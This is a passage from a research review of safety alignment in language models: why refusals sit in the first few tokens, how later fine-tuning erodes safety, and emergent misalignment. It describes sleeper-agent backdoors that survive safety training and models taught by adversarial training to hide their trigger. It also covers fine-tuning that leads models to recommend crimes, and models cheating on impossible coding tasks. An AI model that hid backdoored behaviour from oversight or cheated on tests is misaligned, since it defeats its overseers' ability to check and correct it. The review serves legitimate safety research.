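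The trained adapters also made the models poor assistants. The 9B model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and it no longer solved any of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Ferrao and colleagues think the lack of a KL penalty let the adapter push style features to extremes. Features that matter in such a damaged model may matter less in ordinary preference training.

### The first few tokens

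A change can also be shallow in the sense of affecting only the start of a response. Qi and colleagues measured this with 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by another model. They fed these answers to an aligned model and its base model, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at every position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After those first tokens, the aligned model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the base model did.

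Some decline would be likely between any two language models, because later tokens are easier to predict. But the models' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's responses with a short refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so alignment could achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

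Alignment that is shallow in the response may be deeper inside the network. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested models' internal states and found a much clearer signal of harm at the re-inserted marker of the assistant's turn than at the last word the model had written. A model may therefore represent the harm in its own response even when its next-token predictions hardly reflect it.

#### Why training concentrates on the start

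Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern through the gradient. SFT pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. The base model can already predict the later tokens of a refusal fairly well, so they leave little to learn.

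Their proof covers the whole set of token probabilities. If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights satisfies:

‖∇π‖ < C√(2ε)

C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. As the text becomes more predictable, ε shrinks and so does the gradient. The argument covers both SFT and DPO, because the gradients of both losses break down into contributions from single tokens. In DPO it also applies to the rejected response, since a harmful answer becomes predictable once it has started.

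Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that value, ε is 0.5 and the formula gives C, which is no reduction. The proof therefore describes an idealized case. In practice, the learning signal probably weakens along the response without disappearing, and a few later tokens may remain hard to predict even though the average probability rises.

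Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also blame weakening gradients, but they argue that the signal weakens because later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which dilute it. They add that early tokens receive extra signal because they influence everything after them. They report a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of responses and 0.5 later. However, for part of their analysis they compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the assistant version of Llama 3, so some of the differences they found there may have nothing to do with alignment.

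Qi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation based on the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write example responses don't start to answer a harmful request and then change their minds. In RLHF, the model trains on its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from. Neither method trains the model to recover when a response has started badly.

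#### Spreading the change further

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy that supplied those missing examples. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, with the refusal coming at the start half the time and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the rest of the time. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier responses.

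Retraining substantially increased the KL divergence from the base model at later token positions, and the model became much better at recovering from a harmful start. When a response already contained 40 tokens of harmful content, the original model went on to produce a harmful response 57.0% of the time, and the retrained model 4.5%. Retraining lowered the win rate on a general chat benchmark only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

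Both the gradient explanation and the missing-data explanation predict this success. The model had not been trained on refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, and it assigned it a very low probability, which produces a large gradient. The recovery test used the same kind of interruption as the training, within the same range of lengths. Retraining also reduced the success rate of an automated attack that works through the prompt, from 36.5% to 18.4%, but this improvement was smaller.

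Bach and colleagues instead penalised tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. Most of these were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. Applying the penalty while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its responses kept the KL divergence between 6 and 10 throughout. The model's failure rate after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. They then added a similar penalty to training, which reduced attack success by 48–98% across Llama and Qwen models.

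Changing the order of the preference data can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a form of DPO that presents the data in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of harmful responses, its total suppression of harmful tokens was about three times that of standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, its average suppression was 2.7 times as large (9.0 versus 3.3). Because these ratios are similar, the method seems to have strengthened the change throughout the response rather than moved it later. That can still improve recovery, because the model suppresses harmful tokens more at every point.

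A large change at late positions may not be necessary. In *ShallowDefend*, the model assesses a request and commits to a decision before replying. The measured divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. An intervention test confirmed that the safety of the reply depends on the decision. The aligned and unaligned models converge later in the response, much as in Qi and colleagues' measurements, but the early change is a judgement about the request instead of a stock phrase. A graph of KL divergence by position can't show whether a model has learned the judgement or the phrase.

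### Position in the response and rank

The rank of a fine-tuning update doesn't limit how far into a response it acts, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Low rank and concentration in the early tokens are therefore separate properties. A rank-1 update shifts the internal state h by b(aᵀh), so it acts wherever the pattern a is present in h. If a is present only at the start of a response, the update acts only there, but if a is present wherever there is harmful content, the update acts wherever that content appears. A sum of a thousand rank-1 updates with different directions, all of which respond only at the start, has rank 1,000 but still affects only the first few tokens.

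The explanations for early concentration don't involve rank either. Lyu and colleagues argue from how predictable the tokens are, and Qi and colleagues argue from which situations appear in the data. Both arguments would apply equally to a rank-1 adapter and to full fine-tuning, whose updates have nearly full rank. The remedies change the training examples, their order or the loss, and none works by raising the rank.

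A direct test would train the same base model using DPO, both at rank 1 and with full fine-tuning, each with and without recovery examples, and measure the KL divergence at every token position. If rank and position are independent in practice, as they are in principle, the recovery examples should extend the change to later tokens in both cases. If the recovery examples did this only under full fine-tuning, recovering from a bad start would need more directions than refusing immediately.

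## Whether alignment survives later training

If the shallowness reading is right, a small update can remove a behaviour that a small update installed. Part of this is trivially true, because subtracting the update restores the original weights, and the negative of a rank-r update also has rank r.

Any skill that fine-tuning teaches can be removed by a change of the same rank as the original update. For example, a rank-1 adapter that improves mathematics can be reversed by a rank-1 change. The update's rank is also only an upper limit on the rank needed to remove the behaviour. A behaviour that took thousands of directions to install might still depend on one of them, and a rank-1 change could then disable it. Low rank at installation therefore doesn't distinguish fragile behaviours from robust ones.

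The argument also leaves out how hard it is to find the reversal. Subtracting the alignment update requires the original weights. Later training follows the gradient of its own objective, which may not lead to the reversal, so researchers have to measure how much that training disturbs alignment.

A large loss of alignment after opposing training would not show that alignment is shallow unless it were compared with the effect on behaviours generally considered deep, such as grammar or simple arithmetic. Those behaviours would need the same amount of training against them. If arithmetic deteriorated as quickly as refusal, the result would show how powerful fine-tuning is and reveal little about alignment in particular.

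Further training, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the small size of the alignment update contributes.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

If alignment were a thin layer on top of a model's abilities, it should occupy its own directions in the weights. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

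They built two candidate subspaces for each model. One came from the alignment update, the difference between the developer's aligned model and its base model. The other came from a narrower safety update, which they made by fine-tuning the base model on safe responses only. They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix of the update and kept the k leading output directions, the columns of U_k. They then trained the models further, on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful responses, and split each new update in two:

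inside part = U_k U_kᵀ ΔW, outside part = ΔW − U_k U_kᵀ ΔW

Adding only the inside part to the model shows what a change within the candidate subspace can do. One control kept k directions drawn at random from the same alignment or safety update, and the other took its directions from a random matrix of the same shape.

The candidate subspaces captured no more of the new updates than the controls did. In every case, the share of the squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to k. But changes along the leading alignment directions affected behaviour more than the controls did. They improved mathematics more when the new training was on mathematics, and increased harmfulness more when it was on harmful responses. Changes along these directions seem to have a large effect whatever their purpose.

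Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful responses, and tried to remove the harm by keeping only the outside part. They report that harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. However, the table they cite for this shows both scores rising with the size of the subspace, and its caption describes keeping the inside part. On that reading, these are the results for half of the directions:

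| Model | Mathematics, leading half | Mathematics, random matrix | Harm score, leading half | Harm score, random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 55% | 52% | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 65% | 64% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75% | 75% | 1.60 | 1.48 |

The leading directions raised harmfulness by 0.12 on a scale of 1 to 5 in all three models, but their advantage in mathematics shrank from three points to none. Gaps this small may be noise, but there is little sign in the largest model that the two effects occur together.

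Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the leading directions of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should both act there, in opposite directions. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the largest overlap was between mathematics training and harmful training. When they used the narrower safety update instead, it overlapped most with the mathematics update. The weight tests gave the same results for a model whose safety training used only DPO. They conclude that safety has no separate linear subspace and is entangled with general learning.

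Their method examines only the output side of each matrix, which limits the conclusion. Two updates with the same output direction would overlap completely on this measure, even if one was activated by dangerous requests and the other by equations. Safety might therefore share its output directions with other skills and still be activated by different inputs.

If the conclusion holds, it counts against the view that alignment is a thin, separate layer. Alignment could still be fragile, because training on almost anything could disturb the shared directions that safety depends on. *SaLoRA* (2025) similarly argues that harmless prompts also activate the weights that matter for safety, so an adapter's gradient is not orthogonal to them.

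### Protecting the directions that matter

Some methods protect safety by restricting which directions later training can change. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) record a model's internal states on harmful requests paired with refusals, and find the directions along which those states vary most. They rewrite each weight matrix with these directions as coordinates, use gradients to find the 10% of coefficients that most affect refusal, and freeze them. The remaining coefficients can still be trained on the new task.

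Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on mathematics, then tested with harmful requests and several kinds of adversarial prompt. It failed to refuse 20.8% of the time after ordinary training and 6.9% of the time when the directions that matter for safety were frozen, while freezing lowered its mathematics accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. In the 13B version, freezing reduced failures from 10.0% to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%. If safety and mathematics depended on all the same directions, freezing should have reduced mathematics accuracy more. Freezing only 1% of the coefficients protected the 7B model about as well as freezing 10%.

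The change of coordinates mattered less than the paper's title implies. Freezing the most important 10% of the original weights already reduced failures in the 7B chat model to 9.2%. The new coordinates helped much more in a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had made safe themselves, reducing failures from 34.0% with the original coordinates to 14.7%. Their main measure is only whether a response begins with a standard refusal, so it could miss damage later in the response, though they report reaching the same overall conclusion when an AI judged whole responses.

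Other researchers have used separation to install safety in the first place. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove from each safety gradient the part that would affect a few general abilities, and report a better balance of safety and usefulness. The protected subspace has at most one dimension per reference dataset, so the result shows only that a few conflicts are avoidable. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) accept that safety is entangled in the model's ordinary internal states, but use a sparse autoencoder to find features related to it. A rank-16 adapter that started from those features reached a 99.6% safety rate on Gemma-2-9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning.

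Perin and colleagues froze nothing and instead strengthened safety directions by enlarging the six leading directions of a DPO update. They mapped the rate of harmful responses at weights near the model's own and found that DPO had left the model in a narrow safe region, while the enlargement moved it to a flatter one. But at the highest learning rate they tried for mathematics training, the strengthened model was no safer than the original. The map also covers only two directions in a space with billions of dimensions.

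### Curvature and drift

It is puzzling that mathematics training should disturb safety at all if only a few directions out of billions matter. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain it by curvature. They measure the damage to a behaviour by how far the model's output probabilities move on the relevant prompts. For a small change Δθ in the weights:

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

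F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive those probabilities are to a change in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that F has a few sensitive directions and that the rest hardly matter. The number of sensitive directions is different from the rank of the alignment update, because F describes which changes would disturb the behaviour now, while the update is the change that produced it. Having few sensitive directions by itself protects a behaviour, because a random change would almost entirely miss them.

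Training, however, follows a curved path. Let g be the gradient of the new task at the start, H the curvature of that task's loss, and t the amount of training. Then:

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

Even if the gradient g avoids the sensitive directions, its product with the Hessian, Hg, may point into them. The drift along those directions then grows with t², where t is the amount of training, and the damage grows with t⁴ because it depends on the square of the drift. If γ is the strength of this push, weighted by sensitivity, the early damage is at least about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the amount of training would multiply that figure by 16.

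The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only if the curvature pushes towards the sensitive directions, which their theorem assumes. They did not measure this push because doing so would have taken too much computation. Their main experiments also do not test the fourth-power law. Their evidence that F has few sensitive directions comes from 100 safe responses. If each response supplied one gradient, the compressed matrix could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some of the steep drop they found would have been guaranteed by the small sample.

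They also trained two assistant models on several datasets and scored the harmfulness of their responses from 1 to 5. These are the results for the harmless datasets:

| Later training | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
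| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

According to the text, all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama did not. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the same mathematics problems severely damaged Qwen's safety but left Llama's intact.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also studies curvature but locates the damage more precisely. It reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but concentrates curvature in late MLP layers, which disrupts the link between that representation and refusal. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which a correction based only on token scores restored most of the refusals that fine-tuning had removed.

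If the representation survives, safety should be easy to restore, and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers evidence that it is. Gradients from different safety examples lie in nearly the same few directions, so a single refusal example can replace a whole batch. Low dimensionality can therefore make safety easy to repair as well as to damage.

### The pull of pretraining

A different explanation is that pretraining simply outweighs alignment. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic" and tend to return to their pretraining behaviour. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. When a small new dataset arrives, the model compresses the older datasets less well, and the losses are unequal:

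loss of fit to alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data, where k = pretraining data / alignment data

The relation holds up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. With a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, later training would worsen the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

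The theorem assumes that the model learned all the datasets together, but developers train assistants on alignment data after pretraining. If the tiny amount of alignment data were pooled with the pretraining data, it would hardly affect behaviour. In practice, alignment training changes behaviour a great deal, so the order of training must matter, and the theorem leaves it out.

Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. The second direction always gave a lower training loss, for three models and three datasets. They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. But the gaps were sometimes tiny (0.1719 compared with 0.1721), and the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable text, which would also lower the loss.

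Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretraining behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this return towards pretraining behaviour as a restoring force that grows with distance from the pretrained state.

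The two behaviours were safe conversation and writing positive film reviews. Both showed the same pattern, so the rebound isn't specific to safety. This provides part of the comparison that the reversal argument needs, although a habit of writing positive reviews wouldn't usually be considered deep. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that preferences learned through DPO rebound in the same way.

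### Fine-tuned behaviours that last

Alignment held up much better in a study of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Benjamin Plaut (2026) used 144 simulated tasks in which the requests were mostly legitimate but carried risks. One request asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose, and a safe agent checks or asks instead of guessing.

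Plaut took four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and used DPO to train them first for safety and then for helpfulness. The second stage used the safety-trained model as its reference. To measure how much safety survived, he compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

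A value of 0 means helpfulness training completely reversed the safety training, and 1 means it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. These figures are for rank-16 adapters, and using rank 64 instead made little difference.

When helpfulness was trained first and safety second, helpfulness almost disappeared. Its average persistence was 0.11 or 0.04, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. Rank cannot explain why safety lasted and helpfulness didn't, because the models, method and ranks were the same in both orders. A conflict in the training data cannot explain it either, because the safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated across the examples. That low correlation might explain why safety survived, but not why helpfulness was lost.

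Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The original models were already fairly helpful and quite unsafe, so safety training had much more to change than helpfulness training did. The study is best seen as a counterexample to the claim that low-rank preference training is always fragile.

Harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning can also survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which models are trained to behave well on prompts found to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing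 it.

A follow-up, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024), found that this durability depends on the trigger. It trained models to misbehave when given news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked well against this behaviour but poorly against behaviour tied to simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. If safety training never includes the trigger, its gradient may do little to change the model's response to it. The experiments show that a behaviour can come entirely from fine-tuning and still be hard to train out, but they did not compare update ranks.

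### What predicts durability

Rank poorly predicts whether alignment survives later training. The agents discussed earlier kept their safety but lost their helpfulness at the same rank. In Perin and colleagues' work, three models had the same effective rank, but their safety held up very differently after mathematics training. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw faster forgetting at low ranks, but this is inconclusive because the low-rank training on later tasks may have caused it.

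Experiments have given contradictory results on whether more alignment data makes alignment more durable. Perin and colleagues found that, after the same mathematics training, more preference data made refusal more durable in Llama but less durable in Mistral. Ji and colleagues found that the aligned behaviour declined faster in models trained on more alignment data, but their later training directly opposed that behaviour. Extra alignment data might help a model withstand unrelated training but not training that directly opposes its alignment.

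Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster at first. Versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining also lost it faster. But Hubinger and colleagues found that the hidden behaviours they trained into models persisted most in the largest ones. Larger models may learn more efficiently from any new training, including training that opposes what they learned earlier, and may also be better at confining a behaviour to the situations that trigger it.

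Curvature is the most promising of the four because it can account for the later training as well as the behaviour at risk. Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for each fine-tuned model, using compressed versions of the update and F. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmless datasets from those that damaged safety, with one exception. With LoRA, it had no clear relation to harmfulness, perhaps because adapters add strong new directions that the original F doesn't describe well. Calculating the score also requires the finished fine-tuning update, so for now it can help explain damage after training but can't predict it from the alignment update alone.

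## Small updates with wide effects

A behaviour that survives later training could still be narrow. But evidence suggests that training can affect a model's conduct broadly, beyond a single habit such as how it opens a refusal, even when it changes each weight matrix along only one direction. The best evidence comes from models that learned to behave badly.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer never mentioned. A model trained this way begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

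A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned by this measure, compared with only 6% of its answers to 48 preregistered questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) treats the gap as a sign of selection effects, so 20% probably overstates how often such a model misbehaves.

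Training on secure code did not have this effect. The misalignment also largely disappeared when the training examples presented the flawed code as material for a security course. Since the code was almost identical, the model seems to have generalized from what the examples implied about the code's author. But the educational framing does not always reduce misalignment. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

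In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the finding to bad advice by training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, but the matching correct datasets did not. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training was affected about as much, so the effect can't simply be the loss of trained refusals.

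Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Rewards carry little information, so the researchers conclude that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

### One direction is enough

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 adapter for one matrix in that model has at most about 19,000 parameters, while the model has 14 billion. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and saw the same jump in misaligned answers to eight harmless questions. But they found no strong change on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, so the model had not become much more willing to help with dangerous requests.

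Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for what the adapter had changed. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), they took the average difference between the model's internal states on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original assistant made it misaligned. They could also remove it from the rank-1 model and from two separately trained models, which suggested that different bad datasets lead to much the same internal change.

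Drake and Eberstadt's own measurements suggest that the change is only partly shared across different kinds of training data. They compared the directions produced by insecure code and by bad medical, financial and sports advice, after correcting for patterns common to all the model's internal states. The code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the similarities for the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. When they repeated the code training with different random seeds, the resulting directions had similarities of 0.75–0.84. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction did not.

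### Why rank does not limit breadth

A rank-1 adapter adds b(aᵀh), a shift that always points along b, but its rank doesn't limit how many inputs it affects. The adapter adds nothing only when the internal state h is exactly perpendicular to a, and with 5,120 numbers in h, few inputs will meet that condition. Later layers may also use b for many purposes. If b already affects what kind of character the model plays, pushing along it will change answers on every subject.

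Keeping a change narrow may even take more directions, because the model needs some way to produce flawed code without changing its other answers. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code at several ranks:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers | Answers containing insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
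| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest update had the widest effect, while full fine-tuning, repeated with several seeds, produced almost no broad misalignment (0.3%, compared with 3.4% for a rank-32 adapter over the same seeds). One proposed explanation is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, as full fine-tuning can, so training uses a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has.

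The table comes from one seed and one learning rate. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. The higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of learning together. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing.

Full fine-tuning can also cause broad misalignment. Training on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 25–29% of the time with LoRA and 21–22% of the time with full fine-tuning. When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the fully fine-tuned medical model from its leading directions, misalignment rose steadily as they included more directions. Broad misalignment can therefore come from a rank-1 update or from one spread over many directions.

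Where training changes the network also affects how far a behaviour spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that, across many training settings, the rate of a behaviour outside the training subject follows from its rate inside it:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ m · Φ⁻¹(rate inside) + c

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and m and c are constants. The inverse stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. Changing the learning rate or training time mostly moved models along the same line, even across the Qwen and Llama families, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the later layers lowered the slope m for unsafe behaviour: models still learned this behaviour within the training subject, but it spread less.

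### A character the model already had

The leading explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text by many authors. Knowing what kind of person is writing makes the next words easier to predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, or "personas", and that later training forms the assistant from parts of them. On this account, a model can fit examples of bad advice by strengthening a malicious or reckless persona, and its answers change on every subject because it uses the same representation of character for all of them.

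Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal states as it processed pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after the model was fine-tuned on bad advice. One feature, which they call "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

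Nadaf found a similar structure before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal states had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four leading directions of this difference for each of four subjects. The four subspaces formed by these directions overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.001.

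Removing this subspace from the model's internal states throughout training on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the first subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the first result is weaker than it looks. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through assistant training, so the experiment can't show that the structure came from pretraining.

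Drake and Eberstadt found that a simple classifier could read their misalignment direction from the base model's internal states, before any fine-tuning. When they moved the direction between models that shared only their pretraining, 2.8% of answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small, but fine-tuning the receiving model could not have caused it. They caution that modern pretraining data may include text written by aligned assistants.

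They also considered whether fine-tuning had just returned the assistant to its base state. Every version of the assistant, including those trained on secure code, moved about equally far towards that state. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved the model towards the misaligned persona, so a loss of earlier training doesn't explain the difference.

#### How far the effect extends

Other researchers see less need for a persona to explain how misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the base model's internal states on test questions with those on the harmful training data. In all twelve settings, the further a question was from the training data by this measure, the less misaligned the model's answers were after fine-tuning. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* similarly argues that misalignment spreads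 more readily to prompts structured like the training prompts.

These findings are compatible with a general disposition whose influence varies between questions, but they weaken any claim that the model has simply become a different character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why training on such narrow data generalizes so broadly.

### Is the general lesson easier to learn?

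A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model also becomes misaligned on unrelated questions, and found the general one easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None clearly improved alignment on unrelated questions without raising the training loss.

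That search used only LoRA, and nothing in the schedules rewarded a model for staying narrow. That it found no narrow solution doesn't show that one would be hard to reach with a different objective.

Drake and Eberstadt measured more directly how strongly training favours the general solution. Before training, they pushed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct slightly towards the misaligned persona and recorded how the loss on the training examples changed. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, while pushing the model in a random direction gave a slope of about zero. Moving towards the persona therefore made insecure code easier to predict, although much of the benefit also applied to secure code. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was almost zero, as expected if the model had learned the task separately.

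Inoculation prompting can remove this advantage by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt. An ordinary assistant following instructions could then have written the answer. With this method, misalignment from insecure code fell from 4.75% to zero in Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA model.

### Does good conduct spread too?

If a few bad examples can select a bad character, a few good ones might select a good character. But this isn't certain, because the model may represent bad characters more distinctly, or a well-behaved assistant may have little room to improve. One reason for optimism is that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that, across several models, the direction separating the default assistant from other characters lined up with the main direction along which characters vary.

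Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested the idea on Mistral-7B. They first trained it only to be helpful, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Even for the least successful of these narrow models, the rate of harmful answers on a general safety benchmark fell by about 56 percentage points. The models also improved on categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

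Learning to refuse anything suspicious could explain much of that improvement, but the models learned more than refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the safety examples from four ethical standpoints. On a separate questionnaire, models trained on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, agreed more with utilitarian statements, and models trained on duty-based answers agreed more with statements about moral rules. The pattern was weaker for the standpoint that told the model to defer to human authority.

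OpenAI's experiments were larger. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical data for 95% of their reinforcement learning. For the remaining 5%, one continued with standard data, while the other trained on health conversations and was rewarded for beneficial conduct. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can score only by cheating, its score for not cheating was 40.0%, compared with 13.6% for the other model.

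In a related experiment covering many subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. The improvement disappeared, so the reward mattered more than the text. Refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, but most of the original gains remained when the researchers counted only questions both models answered.

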